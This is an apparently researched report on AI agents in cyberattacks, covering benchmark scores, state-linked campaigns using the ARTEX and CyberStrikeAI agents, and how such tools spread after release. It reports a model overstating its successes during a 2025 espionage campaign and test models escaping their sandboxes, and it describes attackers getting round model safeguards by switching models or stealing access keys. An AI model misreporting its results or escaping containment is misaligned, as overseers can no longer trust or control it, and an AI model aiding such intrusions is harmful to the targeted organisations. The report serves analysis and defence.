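ARTEMIS is less of a bargain than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions second place and a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version, which used only GPT-5, came seventh, and just over half its findings were valid.

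The scaffold also mattered. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 points, OpenAI's Codex scored 38.6 and a simpler scaffold called CyAgent scored 19.4. On the short puzzles of Cybench, ARTEMIS was hardly better than CyAgent. This suggests that a good scaffold helps most in long operations, where an agent must track many targets. The two versions of ARTEMIS differed only in their models and scored 95.2 and 53.2, so the model mattered too.

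ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through one, but ARTEMIS missed it. Both versions of ARTEMIS did break into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open its web page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main weakness was therefore recognising flaws, and it could usually carry out the attack once it knew what to look for.

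The test used a large, unfamiliar network, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions that they would normally have blocked. Every participant started with a student-level account. The comparison covered ten hours of work, while most penetration tests last one to two weeks. There were too few participants for statistical tests. The scoring gave more points for difficult exploits, although an easy one can be just as useful to an intruder. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking probably understates what a similar scaffold could do now.

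### Results from newer models

Anthropic's models have improved more gradually since the jump in April. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 gives scores only modestly above those of Mythos Preview on tests such as exploit development. Mythos 5.1, released in September, equalled or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal cyber tests. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, is better at finding vulnerabilities and broke out of its test environment less often.

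Most customers do not get these abilities in full. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In the previous generation, those safeguards passed cyber requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

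Anthropic reports that another of its models, Opus 5, got better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, which is evidence that the two abilities can improve at different rates. Such a model would be more useful to a software maker than to an intruder, but it would still help an intruder who already employs people to write exploits, as an established state hacking service does.

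OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, evaluated Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. These results significantly limit what OpenAI's phrase "well-protected" can mean. One of Astra's new exploits took control of a common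 browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks.

On multi-stage operations, which require an agent to plan and recover from failures, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion tasks, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra was much better than Sol at breaking in but about the same at staying hidden, and a state-linked group that wants lasting access needs both abilities. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, so these figures may understate what its current model can do.

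### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between hosted and open-weight models by finding the earlier hosted model that each open-weight model matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks and Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

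Open-weight models may not match Mythos Preview within seven months of its release. The hosted models in the comparison came out before the jump in April, and AISI warns that it cannot predict from its estimate whether open-weight developers will repeat that jump. Kimi K3 had not done so in July. UK AISI and CAISI found that it never gained full control in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Its one full takeover shows that a state could attack a weakly defended network without a hosted model.

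The practical gap may be smaller than the gap in these scores. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. Someone without special access might therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger hosted one that refuses.

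Open-weight models are also cheaper. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its simulated network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model is weaker on these networks, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus 4.6. The low price would help most against many poorly monitored targets, where failed attempts have few consequences.

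### Testing the same agent on defence and attack

Few tests measure both attack and defence. Balassone and colleagues did so in matches between AI teams and found no clear advantage for the defenders once they had to keep services running. BountyBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues cite, also covers both. It uses real-world systems and expresses the results in dollars, which makes a successful repair easier to compare with a successful attack.

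Endor Labs, a software security company, tested whether Fable 5 could fix vulnerabilities in real code without breaking the program. The model's changes kept the code working in 59.8% of cases but passed the security test in only 19.0%. Endor Labs points out that the cyber benchmarks Anthropic highlighted at the model's launch mostly measure how well a model reproduces vulnerabilities and carries out attacks.

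The 19% does not show that the model is better at attack than at defence, because Endor Labs used different programs from those in the exploit benchmarks, and Fable's safeguards may have passed some of the repair work to Opus 4.8. A fair comparison would give one agent the same flaws to exploit and to fix, with the same time and budget, and would check that each fixed program still worked.

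## Reported cases of state-linked groups using AI agents

Incident reports cover attacks on real networks, where the attackers had something to lose and the targets had security teams, whereas AISI's simulated networks had no defenders. Since September 2025, AI developers and security companies have published several reports that link the use of AI agents to a government. Most of these concern Chinese groups, and most of the 2026 cases involve the penetration-testing agent ARTEX.

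### The Claude Code campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that targeted about 30 organisations, including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes this as the first publicly documented state-backed campaign in which a leading AI model was the main operator.

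The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They put most of their effort into writing software that connected it to well-known open-source penetration-testing tools, rather than into new malware. People set the objectives and rough limits. Claude then mapped networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the intrusions. The attackers' own contribution may still have been large, because in a count of steps a person's decision about whom to attack is only one step, while an agent may run thousands of routine scans.

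According to Irregular, Claude also regularly overstated its successes, claiming access it did not have or presenting public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether stolen passwords worked and whether findings were worth pursuing, which slowed the campaign. The cheaper version of ARTEMIS had a similar weakness in the university test. Only a few of the campaign's attempted break-ins succeeded, according to SOCRadar's *Rise of the AI-Driven Espionage Engine*.

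Anthropic had unusually good evidence of the agent's role because the requests went through its own servers. Outsiders have less evidence. SOCRadar, a threat-intelligence company, lists no attacker domains for the campaign, which makes it harder for them to look for the same group in their own logs. The link to the Chinese state therefore depends mainly on Anthropic's judgement.

### Vapor Panda

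The security company CrowdStrike described a much larger operation a year later, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). CrowdStrike uses the name Vapor Panda for a China-linked espionage group that it first identified in February 2021. The group had mostly spied on governments, think tanks and companies that produce energy and raw materials. CrowdStrike had not seen it use AI tools before.

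On 17 October 2026 the group began using ARTEX, which Chinese developers had released as open source earlier in the year. Over the next 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, using a single server to direct the agents. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) lists many of the targets, including several foreign ministries, the presidency and prime minister's office of a European country, and telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines. One operation targeted 19 US organisations in the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, defence, nuclear and financial sectors.

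ARTEX is a scaffold that works with any language model. Vapor Panda mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, explains that a main agent handed work to planner and worker agents, which recorded what they learned in a shared graph. The agents used familiar techniques, and when one route into a network failed, they tried another.

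A person still directed the operation. The controller sometimes exposed its files to the internet, and CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from it. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the transcripts contained instructions in Chinese, labelled "human instruction" and timestamped in China Standard Time. The operator intervened at decision points, for example by telling the agents to extract administrators' passwords.

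The operator also gave the agents material they could not have found themselves. At a Greek government body, the agent read staff mailboxes using keys from a 2022 file that the operator had supplied. The organisation had probably not changed those keys since then. An established spy service has years of such material, which a newcomer with the same copy of ARTEX would lack.

#### How many break-ins succeeded

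Published figures for the campaign's success differ by a factor of about fifteen. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations. According to *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026), CrowdStrike also said that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed as compromised or showed signs of a successful intrusion. The article's headline reports this as 140 compromised targets.

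| What CrowdStrike counted | Organisations | Share of 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | More than 200 | 100% |
| Intrusions either confirmed or judged successful with moderate confidence | About 140 | About 70% |
| Confirmed activity after a break-in | 9 | Under 5% |

The count of nine covers organisations where the attackers continued working after getting in and installed a backdoor, a hidden program that lets them return. The larger count includes cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the attackers got in at all. CrowdStrike probably uses "moderate confidence" much as US intelligence agencies do, for information that is credible and plausible but lacks enough corroboration.

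Some of the uncertain cases may be false. CrowdStrike had the agents' transcripts, but Claude's behaviour in 2025 is a reason to doubt an agent's own record of its successes. If CrowdStrike relied partly on such records, the count of 140 could include break-ins that never happened. The count of nine could also be too low, because CrowdStrike cannot see inside every victim's network. The evidence supports at least nine serious intrusions and perhaps as many as 140 break-ins of any kind.

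Even the lower number includes important targets. According to Bot Mutiny, CrowdStrike found extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a likely compromise of a third, and a compromised interior ministry in the Middle East.

#### What the agents added

The clearest change was in speed. Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work against hacking groups, told Kapko that human intruders typically issue up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. That is nearly 40 times as many, but it doesn't measure progress, since an agent might try ten commands that fail before one that works, where an expert might need only one.

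The agents were also cheap to run. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, 14 times the limit in AISI's network test. At the prices AISI used, those tokens would cost about $1,200 with Opus 4.6 and about $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The actual cost depends on which models the group used and how it used them, but either sum is trivial for an intelligence service.

CrowdStrike concludes that ARTEX let a small team pursue more targets without changing its basic mission. This is plausible because the same group had worked without AI for years and its list of targets grew when it adopted ARTEX. However, CrowdStrike had an unusually full view of that list because the controller was exposed. Investigators of an ordinary campaign may learn only about the victims who contact them, so part of the apparent growth could come from better visibility.

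#### The link to China

The transcripts strengthen the attribution because an attacker has less reason to plant Chinese text or false timestamps in working files that outsiders were not supposed to see. The backdoor, BLOODALCHEMY, derives from ShadowPad, a malware family that Chinese groups have used for years. Meyers added that the targets were in sectors and regions that Beijing considers economically or politically important.

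In the accounts that Bot Mutiny reviewed, no government or victim has publicly backed the attribution. The evidence that the operator spoke Chinese is strong, but the evidence that they worked for the Chinese state is less direct and depends on CrowdStrike's five-year record of the group.

### Storm-0940 and the ConnectWise attack

Microsoft had reported a separate ARTEX campaign a week earlier and attributed it to Storm-0940, a group it describes as aligned with the Chinese state and active since 2021. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group had used ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since as early as September. Its targets included defence and energy companies, law firms, media organisations and charities.

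In one part of the campaign, the group spent four days ending on 14 October trying to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft recorded more than 151,000 failed attempts and called the effort unsuccessful. According to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, which means the attackers kept trying accounts that an ordinary protection had already locked.

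The next day the group turned to ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers. Its Cloud Backup service had permission to enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems, so the attackers could use stolen credentials for the service to get into many customers' systems at once. Microsoft says they reached more than 2,250 tenants (a tenant is one customer's separate area of the cloud service).

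That number is not a count of victims, and Microsoft did not say how many customers the attackers compromised. It cautioned that a successful login does not prove that they viewed or stole anything. But it found that in several customer systems the agents had changed credentials or privileged accounts so that they could return. Across the wider campaign, most of the targeting failed, but in several cases the group gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting an organisation.

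Microsoft also presents a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute as too fast for human defenders. Its account of the password guessing gives the same figure as the peak rate of failed attempts. A simple script can guess passwords at that speed, and attackers have used such scripts for decades. The follow-on work inside customers' systems is better evidence of what an agent adds, because it involves choosing what to do next in an unfamiliar environment.

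This is one of the few cases in which a named victim, ConnectWise, publicly acknowledged the attack. ConnectWise shut down services and published internet addresses that the attackers had used. Microsoft tied the attack to Storm-0940 because those addresses matched ones from its own investigations. Such a match connects two sets of activity, although attackers sometimes share or rent servers. It does not link either set to China, so that attribution depends on Microsoft's earlier work on the group, which Microsoft still tracks under a provisional "Storm" number.

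### Other reports of ARTEX in state hands

By late November Microsoft had found more users of ARTEX. Its *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups: Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for Chinese state groups and "Sleet" for North Korean ones. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) describes Storm-3358 as financially motivated, so the list contains five state-linked groups and one criminal group.

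Microsoft says these groups use ARTEX to speed up work they already did, such as mapping networks, stealing credentials and attacking web applications. It also says that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft*). These reports are evidence that experienced groups find the agent useful, but much weaker evidence of how often they succeed with it.

Attackers may also have used ARTEX to breach the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the attackers reached a system for analysing public information. Officials said that classified material was not at risk. Investigators suspect China but have not confirmed its involvement. According to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026),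 neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence has confirmed that the attackers used ARTEX. The breach is well supported, but the case can't yet count as a state's use of an AI agent.

### Automated attacks without a known state link

Other cases look technically similar, but it is less clear who was behind them. Zorz describes a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, which the security company Kaspersky investigated. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing agent. They broke in by hand, explored for about a day and then waited two weeks before installing the part of the system that carries out the agent's commands.

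After that, the agent secured its access within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it took less than an hour to move between machines, collect passwords and export a database. The attackers controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after installing the agent, but the stages that Kaspersky timed add up to about six hours, so much of the delay may have come from the people directing the agent.

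Kaspersky found that the scripts contained comments in Chinese and that the attackers restarted their server at times that suggested a working day. It did not connect the campaign to any known group. The attackers were probably Chinese speakers, but they could have been criminals, contractors or officials.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end. Google named the system "exploit_agent" and classes it as an agentic offensive framework. Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026) reports that the system watches widely used software for new patches, works out which flaw a patch fixes, then writes an exploit and uses it, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Researchers have tested the comparison of old and new code in the laboratory,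 and exploit_agent used it in an actual attack.

People still built the system and gave it access to AI models, some of which ran on their own computers. A configuration file contained a note in Russian for the user on where to enter the access keys. So the system automated the intrusions but not the decision to carry out the campaign.

Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google named no state or group, and it attributed the activity to Russian speakers based on comments in the code. One script deleted remote-control programs that rival attackers had left on compromised servers. Criminals who compete for badly protected servers often do this, so the behaviour fits crime at least as well as espionage.

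Whether this was the first such attack depends on the definition. The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers report security flaws to the people affected, had already blamed an autonomous agent for an attack on its network in September. Bot Mutiny, citing BleepingComputer, reports that the institute identified the tool as ARTEX and said the agent went from first access to full control of a machine in 12 minutes. The institute's account is valuable because it comes from a victim rather than a vendor, but it did not name a state either.

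The most autonomous attacks have no established state link, while the operator in the Vapor Panda case kept intervening. Spies have more to lose from a careless mistake, and Otto notes that systems like exploit_agent leave noisy traces. A state group might keep a person in charge even if its agents could work without one. With so few cases, the pattern could also be a coincidence.

Google did report one state-linked project of this kind. A China-nexus group was building its own automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

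### The Binance theft

The Binance theft of October 2026 is the main reported case of attackers using a victim's own AI. According to EconoTimes, Binance traced the theft to an intrusion that had lasted for months, and said it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October.

The hijacked tool's purpose is unclear. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) calls it an internal AI tool, while EconoTimes refers to tools in the plural. A coding assistant, a help-desk agent with access to staff laptops or a security agent could each have provided access to the engineers' devices. The case is therefore not a confirmed takeover of a defensive agent.

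The attribution to North Korea is a formal government one, unlike those in the ARTEX campaigns. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Secret Service joined the FBI in making it within days. The FBI also published the cryptocurrency addresses where it said the group was keeping the money. Anyone can follow the funds from those addresses, but no one can tell from the addresses alone who controls them.

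The FBI's statement concerns who stole the money, while the account of the AI tool comes from Binance, which lost $6.3 billion and has some reason to emphasise an unfamiliar method over an ordinary lapse. Greig also describes thousands of apparently automated transactions that the thieves used to hide the money's origin, but ordinary software can make these, so they are not a sign of an AI agent.

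Ori Segal's view that only the hijacked tool was new is plausible, because North Korean hackers had used the other methods, fake job offers and tampered software, long before language models became useful. If Segal is right, the attackers' gain came from permissions Binance had given its own software. A state could exploit such permissions without an advanced model of its own, as long as its hackers could get into the target's systems.

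### Which kinds of defensive agent appear

Nearly all the reported misuse of defensive agents involves penetration-testing agents. Vapor Panda, Storm-0940 and the other state-linked groups on Microsoft's list all used ARTEX. Google also found two open-source frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI, in activity against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. The 2025 campaign is slightly different because it used Claude Code, a general programming agent, and the attackers combined the repurposed model with conventional testing tools.

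No published case shows a state-linked group using a copied flaw-finding agent. The exploit_agent system does similar work, but Google reported no link between it and a defensive product. No published case shows such a group using a copied response agent either, unless Binance's tool was one.

This fits the expectation that attackers need to change little about a penetration-testing agent except its target. Availability also matters because anyone could download ARTEX, while companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI run their flaw-finding agents on their own servers. But the lack of reported cases involving flaw-finding agents is weak evidence that state-linked groups are not using them. An attacker can search for flaws on a private computer long before touching a victim's network. The victim then sees only the exploit, which looks much the same whether a person or an agent found the flaw.

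### The limits of incident reports

Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. CrowdStrike, for example, reports that Vapor Panda's operators told the agents to look for Windows machines without its Falcon software. This may well be true, but it also promotes the product. Such companies have evidence that few others can see, and a false attribution would damage their reputation. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect what they emphasise, such as the number of organisations targeted or attempts per minute, than to lead them to invent a campaign.

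In November the FBI warned that criminals and states were using ARTEX to breach government agencies and dozens of critical sectors, according to Greig. The warning independently supports the claim that states use the agent, but not the details of any one company's report. Greig also reports that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson denied any knowledge of earlier ARTEX attacks on South Korean banks.

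Few victims confirm what happened to them. ConnectWise, Binance, the Dutch institute and US officials have acknowledged breaches, but most of the organisations that Vapor Panda reportedly entered have not been publicly named. Foreign ministries rarely want to announce that another country has read their communications. Without the victims' accounts, outsiders cannot check what the attackers took or whether an agent or a person carried out the key steps.

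The evidence for the agent's role also varies. Anthropic had the requests sent to its model, and CrowdStrike had transcripts. Microsoft says the most reliable sign of ARTEX is a burst of varied requests, followed at machine speed by the next stage of an attack. Such traffic is useful for raising an alarm but less conclusive than a transcript, because conventional automation can also be fast.

Most failed campaigns go unreported. An agent that tries and fails to break into a hundred organisations may leave only blocked connections, which nobody investigates. Storm-0940's password guessing is an exception because Microsoft runs the login service and could count the failures. Since nobody knows how many other attempts failed, the reported cases cannot show how often attacks using agents succeed.

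The public cases also exclude campaigns that nobody noticed, which may be the more serious gap. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and Vapor Panda left its controller open to the internet. Investigators are bound to find careless users of noisy tools first. A disciplined service that runs a quiet agent on its own hardware might not appear in any report, so the public cases probably reflect ordinary state hackers more than the best ones.

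Adding up the named groups could also count some people twice. CrowdStrike says that Vapor Panda's campaign was separate from Storm-0940's, but other names may overlap. The Hacker News links Vapor Panda to the group that the security company Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, and some researchers treat Earth Estries and Salt Typhoon as the same group. If both are right, CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda and Microsoft's Salt Typhoon could be partly the same people.

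## How security-testing agents spread after publication

ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI both began as free tools for authorised testing. ARTEX was less than three months old when Vapor Panda began using it on 17 October 2026, nine days after its author had withdrawn it. Attackers started using CyberStrikeAI, the agent in the campaign that Kaspersky investigated, months before its owner stopped publishing it in November. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) classes such tools as agentic offensive frameworks once attackers adopt them.

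### ARTEX from release to withdrawal

A Chinese engineer who publishes as Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing site, on 26 July. Within ten weeks it had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). Autumn-27 already had an audience there through ScopeSentry, a program with more than 2,000 stars that finds and scans an organisation's internet-facing systems. Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed machines, describes ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of this kind of mapping, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

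Autumn-27 released ARTEX under the AGPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the code as long as they share their source code on the same terms. The licence does not restrict what people use the program for, and an author cannot cancel it for users who comply. Autumn-27 said that ARTEX was for authorised testing, but only honest users would follow that request.

Attackers began using ARTEX within weeks. Censys found that one of them had left files open to the internet in mid-August, about three weeks after the release. The files came from a campaign against South Korean financial institutions, which CrowdStrike described on 7 October. The attacker broke into a loan enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another, and took sensitive data from both. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) cites the FBI's figure of about 67,000 people whose personal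 information was taken in the South Korean thefts.

CrowdStrike believed this attacker was Chinese, wanted money and was not working for a state, so the earliest known misuse of ARTEX was probably criminal. Microsoft dates the use of ARTEX by Storm-0940, the first known state-aligned user, to September. A spy more careful with files could have started earlier without anyone noticing.

Autumn-27, the project's author, posted a statement on GitHub the day after CrowdStrike's report. It denied any connection with the attacks and said that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" (Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*). Autumn-27 added that the project would receive no more updates and would become closed source. The code disappeared from public view around 8 October, but outsiders cannot tell whether Autumn-27 deleted it or made it private, because GitHub shows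 the same "not found" page in both cases.

### What survived the withdrawal

The withdrawal did not affect existing copies. Any GitHub user can fork a project with one click, and at least one fork of ARTEX came with a promise of continued open-source development. Another was an English translation. The original interface was in Chinese (ABC News, *What is ARTEX*, 2026), so translation made ARTEX easier to use for attackers who cannot read Chinese. In late November, Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing it.

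ReversingLabs, a company that checks software for tampering, examined 184 ready-to-run samples of ARTEX and sorted them into 11 families of forks, all built on the same core. Some had new names, and others had harmless-looking page titles that would mislead anyone searching for the tool. The FBI and Google mention a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, but neither names the seller or links the edition to Autumn-27.

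One ARTEX package on Docker Hub, a site that distributes ready-to-run software, contained a backdoor that gave outsiders control of the computer running it. YAC News, citing a research note by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports about 9,000 downloads. In early November, 62 internet-facing installations were running the tampered version.

The Alliance found no public report that anyone had used the backdoor. If someone did, the victims could include honest testers, whose computers often hold clients' passwords and lists of unfixed weaknesses. The backdoor could also mislead investigators, because an attack from a tampered installation might be the work of someone other than its owner.

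The best-documented state-linked attacks with ARTEX came after the withdrawal. Storm-0940 turned to ConnectWise a week later, and Vapor Panda's campaign began two days after that. Storm-0940 already had ARTEX by September, so its attack shows that the withdrawal did not stop a group with a copy from using it. Vapor Panda could also have downloaded ARTEX before the withdrawal, so the attacks do not prove that new users could still find it easily.

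#### The FBI alert

On 13 November the FBI warned that ARTEX was still spreading through forks, translations, archived copies and the paid edition. The agency listed targets in finance, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. It also said that ARTEX was good at finding systems that get little security attention, such as supplier portals and staff applications (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The two systems in the South Korean case fit this description.

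The alert is official, but it adds limited information about the individual cases because the FBI took most of the details from others. The FBI credits CrowdStrike, the security company Zscaler and CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's institutions, for the details of the South Korean attacks, and Microsoft for those of the ConnectWise case.

The FBI said that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" carry out complex attacks on several targets at once. The exposed files in South Korea are weak evidence of a beginner, because the far more experienced Vapor Panda made the same mistake. ARTEX clearly saves labour, but it is less certain how far it replaces skill, since Vapor Panda's operator still guided the agents.

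The alert spread widely on social media because it coincided with outages at Microsoft 365, several US banks and the US aviation regulator. Stanton reports that no evidence links any of the outages to ARTEX.

### Why the tool and the model spread separately

ARTEX is a scaffold with no AI model of its own. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers, speaking to ABC News, compared the model to a car's engine and the scaffold to the car's body, frame and wheels.

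Developers separate the scaffold from the model for ordinary engineering reasons. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, while a single engineer can write a scaffold. Many models also accept requests in similar formats, so a scaffold needs little change to work with a new one. This lets legitimate testers choose a model that suits their budget or one that keeps a client's data on their own machines.

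The same flexibility makes the combination hard to stop. The FBI names six families of models that work with ARTEX: Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi. If all 11 fork families kept this flexibility, there would be 66 possible pairings of fork family and model family. A developer that blocked every ARTEX user from its models would remove only 11 of those pairings, and the users could switch to another developer's model.

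The FBI says Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on ARTEX servers that attackers controlled. It attributes this to the models' ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. The attacker in South Korea used a DeepSeek Flash model for most of the work but also ran Claude Code and Grok.

A copied scaffold can also become more capable without any change to its code if its user runs it with a better model. ARTEMIS, the unrelated agent in the university test, scored far better with one choice of models than with another. A copy of ARTEX from October 2026 could therefore be more dangerous in 2027 than when its author withdrew it. Better safeguards on new models, or defenders who have learned to recognise ARTEX, could offset some of that gain.

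Attackers can also steal access to models. Amazon found that China-nexus groups had used ARTEX to steal the keys customers use to log in to AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the models that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the search. A group that works this way needs no account of its own, which makes a developer's checks on new customers less effective.

Attackers can also swap other parts of an attack. ARTEX does not include command-and-control software, which intruders use to direct the machines they have hacked. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) reports that operators often ran separate programs for this alongside it. Ideas can spread even when nobody copies code. ARTEX's documentation cited Cairn, another Chinese-developed agent that attackers have adopted, as a design reference.

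### CyberStrikeAI

CyberStrikeAI's misuse was publicly known months before ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought the project in late September 2026. Brownie2019, in *CyberStrikeAI tool adopted by hackers for AI-powered attacks*, relays a BleepingComputer report on a hacking operation that compromised more than 500 FortiGate firewalls in five weeks in early 2026. A researcher at the security company Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI running on a server that the attacker had used. This links the attacker to the tool but does not show how much of the hacking the tool did.

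TrendAI, the business security division of Trend Micro, examined an October campaign through a server that the attacker had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how CyberStrikeAI divided an attack among 44 agents, from the first search for weaknesses to the theft of data. The platform could also produce fake login pages in Japanese.

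The platform had checked at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan, for weaknesses and had written a report on each in the same format. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", so 19 is not a count of successful break-ins. One would expect uniform reports from a testing product, since testers have to give clients a record of their findings.

TrendAI found no evidence that the same people were behind two other operations against Japan, in which skilled humans did more of the work. In one, a language model helped a person to plan and to develop tools. In the other, AI only helped write the operator's tools and scripts.

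In the campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America, the attackers broke in manually and used CyberStrikeAI afterwards. In the Japanese campaign, attackers also used it to look for a way in. Attackers can therefore use only some of an agent's functions, and groups that are already good at breaking in may want it mainly for what they do once inside.

#### The Italian and Swiss warnings

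In late November the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned organisations about automated attacks. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) lists five tools in connection with the warnings: ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness. Italy's national incident response team said agents could combine minor weaknesses into a serious attack and write malicious code as they went. In its view, loosely organised groups can now achieve results that used to require skilled operators.

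The Swiss National Cyber Security Centre said that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October. This is a sign of rapid adoption, but the number would also rise if more companies were testing their own networks.

#### ThreatBook ends the project

ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version about two months after buying it and said it had permanently removed the code from GitHub. An archived copy of the project's page from 10 October already showed more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars, and some independent forks stayed online after the removal. ThreatBook told users to question the safety of any fork they came across, which is reasonable advice after the backdoored copy of ARTEX. But removing the original also took away the version that users had most reason to trust.

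### Earlier testing tools that attackers adopted

Cobalt Strike went on sale in 2012. Its makers kept the source code private and screened their customers, but attackers used it anyway, often in pirated copies. The Russian hackers behind the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign were among its users. TechRadar considers ARTEX's history similar, but the two tools' owners could respond in different ways.

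Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, could treat unauthorised copies as piracy. In 2023 Fortra and Microsoft obtained a US court order against servers that ran them, and in 2024 an international police operation took down nearly 600 internet addresses. Fortra said in 2025 that sightings of unauthorised copies had fallen by 80% in two years. Cobalt Strike has not disappeared, and Censys found it on some of the servers that ran ARTEX in 2026. Still, it is possible to reduce the misuse of a testing tool, at least when a company with money and a legal claim keeps trying for years. Autumn-27, however, had given everyone permission to copy ARTEX, so an honest user's fork is legal.

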